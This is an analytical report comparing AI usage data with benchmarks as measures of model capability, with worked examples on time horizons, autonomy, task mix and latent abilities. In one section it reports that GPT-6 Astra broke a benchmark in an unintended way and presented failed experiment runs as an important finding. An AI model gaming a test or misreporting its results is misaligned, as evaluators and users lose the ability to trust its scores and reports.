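Claude.ai usage data suggest a longer time horizon than METR's tests do, but records from inside other AI companies suggest a shorter one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's for matched models. A separate comparison, using an estimate for the best models on 1 September, implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

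Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which is plausible, but the size of the gap is less certain. Naam estimated these models' horizons from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If 15% of real tasks lack a necessary file or have no solution, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

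OpenAI's results look much better at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If three hours is typical of those tasks, and if this figure and the 12-minute horizon describe similar models, the type of curve METR uses would put OpenAI's 50% horizon at about 2.3 hours. An agent can therefore fail one in five jobs that take a person about a quarter of an hour and still complete nearly half of those that take two to four hours. Horizons from tests and from real work are comparable only when both use the same success rate.

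### Autonomy depends on the product

Autonomy measures how much the AI decides for itself. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Maths, translation and simple questions scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest because they leave more choices open. A flawless translation can score as low as a clumsy one, so the score depends more on the task than on how well Claude did it.

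The score also depends on the product. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they asked Claude to make. Claude Code also runs on stronger models, with Opus serving 54% of its sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But a 0.26-point gap remained among Sonnet conversations, so the model doesn't explain all of the difference. If 30% of conversations moved from chat to Claude Code, average autonomy could rise by about 0.1 points without any new model.

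The number of actions Claude takes per instruction has similar problems. In the Claude Code study, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41%. Most of the raw difference therefore comes from other differences between novices' and experts' sessions.

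An agent that takes more actions isn't always more capable, since one agent may open thirty files to find a bug that a better agent finds in the second file it opens. A long chain of actions is good evidence of ability only if the result is also good, and comparisons are fair only between jobs of the same kind in the same product.

### How success can fall while ability rises

Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks people bring are easy. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A new version succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. People notice, and soon half of the tasks they bring are hard. The overall rate falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

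The agent has improved on both kinds of task, but its published success rate has fallen by 5.5 points. The new version would have scored 86% on the old mix of tasks, and the old version would have scored 60% on the new mix. Either comparison shows the improvement because it holds the mix fixed. A change in the mix can also hide a decline, if people respond to a worse model by giving it only easy work.

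Anthropic warns that its graph of success by task length might not show improvement even if models get better, because users may bring harder versions of the same O\*NET task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity. It reports that agents used by OpenAI's researchers were handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. If both trends are real, an easier mix of tasks cannot explain the rise in success.

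Publishing success rates separately for each range of task length would help, but success also depends on the type of task. In the November figures that Udinmwen reports, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If researchers asked for more checks and less inference code, the success rate for a given length could rise with no change in the agents. The ranges also need to be narrow. Once agents can handle ten-hour jobs, people may start giving them forty-hour ones, and a category for "over eight hours" would combine both.

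Each measure needs different things held fixed before a change in it is good evidence about capability:

| Measure | What needs to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Judged or verified success | Task difficulty and type, users' expertise, the way success is checked |
| User feedback | Task difficulty and type, users' expectations |
| Length or value of delegated tasks | The success rate, and the method of estimating length or value |
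| Share of sessions spent on repairs | The amount of new code and the age of projects |
| Autonomy and actions per instruction | Task difficulty and type, the product, the quality of results |

The success rate on tasks of similar difficulty comes closest to measuring capability. The length of delegated tasks is the main measure for which difficulty should not be held fixed, because it tracks changes in difficulty, but it must be paired with evidence that the longer tasks succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI already estimate task length, and Anthropic also rates success. They could publish monthly success rates for each kind of task and range of length.

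## Do shifts in usage show progress before benchmarks do?

No published case clearly shows usage data revealing progress in a domain before benchmarks did. In software and mathematics, usage lagged behind test results. For images, office work and scientific research, the available dates don't establish which came first.

### What would count as a lead

To show that usage rose before benchmark scores did, an analyst needs four dates for the same domain: when usage began to rise, when benchmark scores began to rise, and when each change became public. The publication dates matter because people outside a company get no early warning from a change that appears only in its logs.

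Let *U* and *B* be the dates on which usage and benchmark scores turned, and *d*<sub>U</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> the delays before publication. Usage gives the earlier warning by

(*B* + *d*<sub>B</sub>) − (*U* + *d*<sub>U</sub>)

days, and a negative result means that benchmarks gave it. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 September that is much better at legal drafting, and publishes its test scores the same day. Lawyers take two weeks to notice, so use turns upwards on 15 September. If September's usage figures come out on 26 October, the result is −55 days.

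Usage can change before a benchmark shows progress, but the usage data can still be published later. Suppose there is no test of legal drafting when a model is released. Lawyers start using the model, and two weeks later, on 1 October, a university publishes a new test with results that show the improvement. The usage figures come out 25 days after those results.

Nobody appears to have published a formal test of whether usage leads benchmarks. Economists often use a Granger test for this kind of question. For one domain, let *u* be the usage share and *b* a benchmark index, both monthly, and estimate

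Δ*b*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + Σ β<sub>k</sub> Δ*u*<sub>t−k</sub> + Σ γ<sub>k</sub> Δ*b*<sub>t−k</sub> + error,

where *k* runs over, say, the previous three months. If the β terms differ from zero, past changes in usage help to predict scores even after past scores have had their say. Swapping *u* and *b* tests whether scores predict usage.

There is not yet enough data for this to work well. OpenAI's Signals covers 27 months, which gives 26 monthly changes. Each observation needs three months of history, so only 23 are usable for estimating seven coefficients. The best benchmark score also changes only in months when somebody releases a better model. The analyst would also have to use each month's figures as OpenAI first published them, since later revisions contain information that nobody had at the time.

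Changes in the pace of benchmark progress can also take a long time to recognise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines many tests into one scale, found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast around March 2024, but it was not published until December 2025, about 21 months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

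Each score was public within days or weeks, but more than a year passed before researchers could show that the trend had changed. Usage data might have shown the change sooner, but Signals starts in July 2024 and Anthropic's index in 2025, so neither has enough data from before the change for comparison.

### Why benchmarks start ahead

A company can run benchmarks on a model before anybody outside has used it. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra included results from OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

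Usage changes only after the release, and the company then needs time to sort the conversations and publish the totals. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the study of 207,049 research sessions, came out 36 days after the last session in its sample. That is quick by the standards of this field:

| Usage data | Period | Published | Delay after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, Tomlinson and colleagues | January – September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 to 10 months |
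| January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic | November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | About 2 months |
| Pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic | April – May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 87 days |
| Research sessions, Anthropic | 2 August – 30 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 36 days |
| Signals v3.0, OpenAI | July 2024 – September 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 26 days |

The earlier a change happens in the period a report covers, the longer it takes to reach readers. If people had started using Bing Copilot for something new in January 2024, readers would have learned of it about 18 months later. Even in Signals, a change in the middle of September took 41 days to become public.

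Continuous sampling makes it easier to date a change in usage but doesn't by itself speed up publication. Anthropic could date the April surge in tax questions to the day, but readers of the index learned of it on 26 June, 73 days after it peaked. Anthropic or OpenAI could probably shorten such delays a good deal, since software sorts the conversations. They have less control over how long people take to notice that a model has improved.

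Mogensen and Stockton report Ajeya Cotra's proposal that companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, for example every three months. If they did, benchmarks would show progress even further ahead of usage data than they do now.

### Where usage could still come first

Usage data is most likely to show progress before benchmarks do in work that nobody tests well. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They left out government and real estate because they expect the strongest models to matter more elsewhere. That choice makes sense for tracking the most valuable work, but GDPx would miss a model that suddenly became good at preparing planning applications. If thousands of planning officers started using that model, usage data might contain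 the first evidence of the improvement.

Usage data can show progress in a field before benchmarks do only if no benchmark covers that field and enough people use AI for it to show up in the data. Planning applications, for example, might be too rare for OpenAI to report separately.

Usage could also lead where models already score near the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tracks models across several tests, including three years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year in the study's data. Scores rose over time until the easier tests were close to their ceiling. A simple model of test-taking shows why a ceiling hides progress. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty *b*, the chance of a correct answer is

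*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*)).

When the model's ability θ equals the question difficulty *b*, it gets half of such questions right, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73%. When θ is four units above *b*, the same gain raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On a 30-problem test, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so an improvement of 1.1 points would usually go unnoticed.

But when models reach the ceiling of one test, harder tests can still measure progress in the same domain. The same study combined easy and hard tests, and its estimates of ability kept rising with newer models in all four domains it covered. Usage data could show progress that benchmarks miss only until someone writes a harder test, which tends to happen quickly in mathematics and programming.

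A new product or a lower price can make an existing ability worth using. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years. Suppose an agent can already reconcile a shop's invoices, but this costs $10 and saves the owner $5 of work. After one quarter the cost is $5.30, and after two it is $2.81. Shops then start using the agent, six months after a benchmark could have shown that it could do the job.

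In that example, usage lags behind the benchmark, and an analyst who interpreted the increase as new ability would be wrong. Usage leads only if the benchmark understated what the model could do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that low scores can come from incidental failures instead of a lack of ability. A model might fail an accounting test because the test software can't open a spreadsheet format. If a new product can open the file and accountants start using it, their usage shows an ability that the test failed to measure.

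### How the timing worked out in five domains

| Domain | Benchmarks and other results | Usage | Verdict on usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Faster progress from 2024 | Agents spread from 2025, and widely in 2026 | Lagged |
| Mathematics | Faster progress from 2024; Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 | No matching rise in general usage data | Lagged |
| Images | No dated turn in scores | Spike in April 2025 | Cannot be told |
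| Office work | Tests available by early 2026, but no dated turn in scores | Rapid uptake of agents from February 2026 | Cannot be told |
| Scientific research | Separate scores, no common trend | One snapshot, August – September 2026 | Cannot be told |

The table compares the dates of the changes themselves. Adding publication delays would make usage look later still.

### Software and mathematics

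Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in two areas, programming and mathematics. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on the three measures where progress accelerated. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose results are harder to check automatically.

Coding agents came later. Anthropic released Claude Code as a command-line tool in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*. Desktop apps for these agents followed in 2026, and Codex's weekly users then grew more than sixfold in a few months. Anthropic notes that agents' presence on GitHub has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

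The length of the lag is uncertain, but a reasonable estimate is several months to more than a year. Anthropic's comparison starts in late 2025, but that date does not mark a change in uptake, and agents must have had some users from the day they came out. ChatGPT's chat records would not have shown this uptake, because coding was moving to other products.

One objection is that the benchmark scores that began rising faster in 2024 measured a different skill from the one agents need. Epoch AI's fourth measure gives this some support, because it showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. METR's time horizon did accelerate, and it measures work much closer to what coding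 agents do. At most, then, the objection means that the lag between benchmarks and usage was shorter.

In mathematics, test results are further ahead. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, which Claude had helped to find, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

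ChatGPT's usage data shows no sign of this progress. Technical help, of which mathematical calculation is only one part, had shrunk to 4.6% of messages by September 2026. If OpenAI took as long to publish November's figures as it did to publish September's, they would appear on 26 December at the earliest.

Even if a model transformed research mathematics, published usage shares would probably not show it. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each started sending ChatGPT 100 extra messages a day about research problems. Those 100,000 messages would be about 0.004% of the 2.6 billion that users on ChatGPT's individual plans sent each day in June 2025. A sample of a million messages a month would contain about 38 of them, too few for OpenAI to publish as a separate category.

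Benchmarks can also separate mathematics from programming, which the topics in Signals can't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by domain. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If mathematicians moved to Astra and programmers to Fable, OpenAI's technical-help share might not change.

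Records of what mathematicians do are more promising than shares of all messages. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean account of Anthropic's research study, reports that mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists use Claude heavily relative to how many of them there are. Stewart also notes that AI has a growing role in mathematics publications, measured by authors' disclosures. But papers take months to write, so these disclosures are likely to lag behind both AI's ability and mathematicians' use of it.

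### Images and office work

The spike in multimedia use in April 2025 has an unusually clear cause, ChatGPT's new image generator. OpenAI's paper showing the spike came out in September, after people interested in the generator had already seen its images.

The comparison still lacks a date when benchmark scores for images shifted. Programs have difficulty judging whether a picture is good, so testers often show people images from two models and ask which they prefer. Unless the company provides early access, this voting can start only when the model is available, which is also when people start using it. Image tests may therefore have no head start over usage data. But Signals reports monthly figures, which would not show the order of two events a few days apart. OpenAI could settle this with daily counts for March and April 2025.

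The uptake of agents in office work is well documented for the first half of 2026. Axios reports that the number of knowledge workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers using it. Among knowledge workers, data analysis was the fastest-growing task, up 110% in a week, while research grew by 37%. At that rate, use for data analysis would grow 19-fold in four weeks, so the 110% figure probably reflects a brief surge or a small starting number.

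Tests of office work already existed by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, noted that recent benchmarks had begun to measure economically valuable tasks and real remote work. But nobody has identified when scores on such tests started to rise faster. Codex's growth also followed the simultaneous release of a new model and a desktop app, so the change in usage may have little to do with ability.

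People also started using these agents well before models could do office work to a professional standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models in October on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

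Usage can rise as soon as a partial result saves time, which may be long before the result is good enough to use without corrections. Office workers took up agents in large numbers in the spring, but by Epoch AI's standard, agents still could not do office work in October.

The order is clearer in one small case from the same test. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is what one would expect if organisations test a tool before relying on it, but one chart task can't represent the rest of office work.

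### Scientific research

Anthropic's study of researchers is the most detailed attempt so far to compare use with ability in a single profession. It used one classifier to identify sessions that were scientific research and another to assign each of them to a field and a task in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks built with the help of language models in the style of O\*NET. The sample included only individual plans and left out automated calls to Claude Code.

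Anthropic tested the classifiers on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. 박 reports that they identified the correct field 83% of the time and the correct task 69% of the time. Half of the transcripts contained the wording of the correct label, and without those, task accuracy fell to 64%. Comparisons between broad fields are therefore much safer than claims about a particular task. When Anthropic kept only the sessions its classifier was confident about, the study's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

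The study then compared AI use with a rating of how well AI could in theory do each task. According to EconoTimes, tasks in the top fifth were about twice as common on Claude as the time researchers spend on them would suggest, and four times as common on Claude Code. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which include most physical work, hardly appeared. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up the result as scientists using AI most where it already performs well, and not for the problems they consider hardest.

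This supports the idea that use reflects usefulness, but it doesn't show which came first, because the sessions cover two months and the ratings don't change over that time. The ratings also came from a language model, which may have learned from its training text what people already use AI for. If so, part of the match between ability and use is circular.

Usage also varied by product. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of sessions on Claude and 2.1% on Claude Code, but 8% on Claude Science, a research product that entered testing on 30 June. If researchers moved a fifth of their Claude sessions to Claude Science and the share within each product stayed the same, the combined share for the two would rise from 4.2% to about 5.0%, an 18% increase, even if the models had gained no new ability.

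Benchmark results in the sciences are also hard to match with usage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Into Labs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of laboratory procedures, against 0.79 for people and 0.74 for the previous Sonnet. People were already using Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, nine months before Anthropic's research sample began. Yet chemists and medical researchers still used Claude less than expected for the size of their professions.

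The test covers too little of the work to show that this is a lag. A chemist who spends the day running reactions has few questions to ask about protocols, however good the answers are. EconoTimes also lists reasons why scientists might not ask for ideas: some prefer to have their own, and some idea work happens in sessions that the classifier labels as something else.

Other records of how scientists use AI don't show a shift that can be dated either. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics in *Science at the Frontier*. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, whereas data analysis was the most common use on Claude. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026) describes 258,000 queries to its own research tools, which were seven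 times as long as traditional searches. Ai2 found that researchers had brought habits from general chatbots, so their queries would have changed even if Ai2's tools had not.

Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. If OpenAI repeats the measurement and finds that follow-ups have become rarer for expert requests within the same task, this would suggest better answers, or at least more trust in them. Checking a sample of the answers would show whether they had improved.

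An experiment now under way may help analysts estimate how much of a rise in use to expect from availability alone. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the first stage of the study, which gives randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code and can show how much access changes research.

Anthropic could repeat its snapshot every quarter with the same classifiers to test whether usage shifts before benchmark scores do. SciNet is free to use, so outside researchers could sort benchmark questions into the same tasks. They would then have scores and usage for matching categories, which are not available for any of the other four domains.

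### Benchmarks can hide differences too

An early score can still be misleading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated Epoch AI's test on six newer models in November 2026. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

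In October, Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174. OpenAI's new model matched that score, so it must have gained roughly eight points. If the two rounds of the work test are comparable, these similar gains on the index came with very different results on the test, where Anthropic's model rose from 65% to 82% and OpenAI's stayed at 65%.

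Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of professional tasks, but described it as bad at software engineering. Astra and Fable tied on an index, and Fable did better in one organisation's daily work. These results can all be accurate because each test covers different tasks.

But some differences come from faults in the tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that developers can optimise a model for any task precise enough to put in a benchmark, so the model may score well without gaining the wider ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many models may have trained on the benchmark questions. In October, Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break a board-game benchmark from Epoch AI.

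Usage data probably would not have revealed the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra any sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic publish separate figures with different categories, so outsiders cannot track researchers who switch from one company's model to the other's. Kan and colleagues also describe Fable 5.2 as expensive, and some people would choose Astra for its price even if they thought Fable did better work.

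Users may not notice the faults that Epoch AI's graders found. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A busy researcher might have accepted the finding without checking it, and a classifier reading the transcript could have counted the session as a success.

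Hand-graded tests on real work can fill part of the gap between benchmarks and usage, and testers can run them as soon as they have access to a model. *Open-World Evaluations* introduces CRUX, a project to run such tests regularly. However, these tests are slow and expensive. Epoch AI's October test covered five categories of task at one organisation, and most occupations have no comparable test.

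## What does usage miss when people do not try what models can do?

A latent capability is something a model can do but its users rarely ask it to do. It can improve for months while usage in its domain stays flat. Usage data alone cannot reveal it, because a task nobody tries looks the same in the records as a task the model can't do. Researchers have to compare usage with other evidence, such as ratings of what models could do, workers' own estimates, or the habits of people with unusually good access.

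### Why abilities go unused

Finding out what a model can do takes effort. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a physicist's account of working with Claude, describes letting the model look for problems that suited it. This led to a toolkit for exact calculations, with possible uses in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of the connections Claude found were correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. A scientist without the time or colleagues to do this would have left the ability unused.

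*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of surveyed US adults who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Differences in know-how may also explain part of this gap. But the staff probably do more programming than most people, and they have reasons to think well of their employer's product.

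Sometimes the model lacks access to the files or systems it needs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials or access in 12% of cases. Usage data includes those attempts, but it would miss someone who never asks because they know the agent can't open the client database.

Checking a model's work can take more effort than the work is worth. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, which found strong demand for ways to check AI output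 and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A scientist with a backlog has little reason to ask for more hypotheses, even if a new model generates better ones.

However, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers that people bring high-stakes work to Claude more often than earlier research had suggested.

Rules and privacy concerns can also limit AI use. Bick and colleagues compared AI use in a national survey of US workers with scores that predict which jobs AI will affect. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted. The researchers suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills may explain the gap.

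Finally, using an ability may require an organisation to change how it works. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Johnston and colleagues compare this with the arrival of electricity in factories. Many owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors.

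### How Anthropic measures unused potential

Anthropic's 2026 study of AI and the labour market compares two measures, one of which is theoretical exposure, the share of a job that a language model could in principle speed up. This measure comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, who gave each O\*NET task a score, β, of 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if this would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

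Observed exposure is based on what people do with Claude. A task counts as covered if it is theoretically feasible and appears often enough in work-related use. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works on the task together with Claude gets half weight. In simplified form,

theoretical exposure = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>β<sub>i</sub>

observed exposure = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>,

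where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of working time spent on task *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not, and *a*<sub>i</sub> runs from 0.5 for joint work to 1 for full automation. To compare groups of occupations, Anthropic then averages the results by employment.

Suppose a medical secretary's job consists of four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | β | Use of Claude | Adds to theoretical | Adds to observed |
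|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing up letters | 40% | 1 | Automated | 40 | 40 |
| Answering questions about records | 30% | 0.5 | Joint work | 15 | 15 |
| Preparing prescription refills | 20% | 1 | None | 20 | 0 |
| Greeting patients | 10% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 75% | 55% |

The 20-point gap comes from refills. Anthropic gives a similar case from its own data. Eloundou and colleagues gave authorising drug refills a β of 1, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it.

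In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94%, but observed exposure is only 33%. Observed exposure is 75% for computer programmers, so it must be far lower for other jobs in that group. In office and administrative work, theoretical exposure is also high, at 90%, while observed exposure varies by job. Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%, among the highest of all jobs.

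Part of the gap comes from the half weight. The 33% in computing could mean that people use Claude for tasks that fill 33% of working time and fully automate all of them, or it could mean that they use it for tasks that fill 66% and always work alongside it. The feasible work left untouched would be about 61% of working time in the first case and 28% in the second.

About 30% of US workers, including cooks and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero. Claude may still be useful for some of what they do. People often ask Claude for recipes, but Anthropic classes more than 80% of those conversations as personal, and observed exposure counts only work use. It also leaves out all use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

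### Does theoretical exposure overstate what models can do?

Theoretical exposure is an estimate of time saved that is not based on any test of the model's work. A model that halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract may still make mistakes that only a lawyer would catch. A score of 0.5 also rests on the assumption that someone could build the necessary software. So the gap between theoretical and observed exposure probably includes many tasks that models can't yet do well enough to be useful.

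Anthropic's December 2025 survey of its own staff supports this objection. Most respondents used Claude frequently but said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Engineers preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. The respondents had excellent access to the models, so ignorance or missing software can hardly be the whole explanation for the limited delegation.

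Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks with a β of 0.5 or 1. This suggests that the β scores rarely rule out tasks people find useful, but it can't show that the unused tasks are feasible.

The scores may also be too low by now, since they reflect what language models could do in early 2023. This matters even more for tracking progress, because β stays fixed. The gap can narrow when people use Claude more, but it can't widen when a new model gains an ability. The comparison would therefore miss growth in unused abilities unless someone rated the tasks again.

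### Workers see more potential than usage shows

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, a measure it calls reported exposure. Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used each band's midpoint. It linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. Across occupations, reported exposure was higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure.

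The second result is unsurprising, because doing a task alone is a stricter standard than halving the time it takes. The first suggests that workers know of abilities that the usage figures miss. But observed exposure also averages over every task in an occupation, and no one person does them all. A programmer who only writes tests may truthfully say that AI can do nearly all of their work, even though programmers as a group do many other tasks.

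The sample is also skewed. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Having too many programmers doesn't by itself create the gap, because Anthropic compares the measures within each occupation. A more serious problem is that the survey reached only Claude users with at least five sessions, so within each occupation it probably over-represents people for whom AI works well.

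Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks. If a manager has Claude write scripts, that could raise management's reported exposure, but the work would count towards programming's observed exposure.

People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Experienced workers may have harder jobs, or they may notice mistakes that beginners miss. If beginners overestimate AI, part of the gap between reported and observed exposure comes from their error.

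Bick and colleagues provide better evidence of unused ability. They surveyed both workers who use AI and workers who don't, showed them the ten most important tasks for their occupation, and asked which they did regularly and which they used AI for. For most tasks, fewer than half of the people who did the task used AI for it. A model that helps some workers with a task could probably help many of the others. It is unclear how many, because the same O\*NET task can differ between jobs in difficulty, confidentiality or the software it requires.

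The survey also shows that predictions of what AI can do explain its use poorly. Depending on the score, they accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations.

### Three groups with access to Codex

The three groups in OpenAI's Codex study offer the closest thing to a natural experiment, because all of them had access to Codex in the same weeks of 2026. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. It did not:

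| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran agents in parallel that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task such as preparing a weekly report. The last two rows show that Codex users outside OpenAI worked in similar ways whether they had individual or organisational accounts, but the two groups differed in how many people used Codex at all.

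The token figures show that Codex's higher token share in organisations reflects wider adoption, not heavier use by each adopter. If 1% of individual users produced 16.5% of tokens with Codex, each of them got about 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT. In organisations, the ratio was about ten. OpenAI's staff differed in both adoption and use per adopter.

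Legal work shows the sharpest contrast between Codex use inside and outside OpenAI. Outside OpenAI, Codex produced only 1.9% of the output tokens of the average organisational user in a legal role. Inside OpenAI, legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026, but its share of their tokens reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and a wider effort to spread Codex at the time. Codex was also improving, but outside lawyers had access to it too and still barely used it, so a better product was evidently not enough to make them switch.

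This supports the idea that usage can fall far behind ability, but differences between the groups weaken the comparison. OpenAI's staff had no usage limits and knew the models well. Their work is often closely related to the systems they build, and they may have had new models before the public did. A lawyer at OpenAI probably also handles different matters from a lawyer at a hospital, with different rules about where documents may go. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

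The 99.8% is Codex's share of what the two products wrote. It leaves out work that people did themselves, so it doesn't show that Codex could do nearly all of the staff's work. It also doesn't measure quality. Some of the change was people switching from one product to the other, since about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool and may have resembled ordinary chat. The average person outside OpenAI could probably get more from Codex than they do, but these figures don't show how much more.

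### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic also looked for unused model ability among people who already use agents by measuring how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

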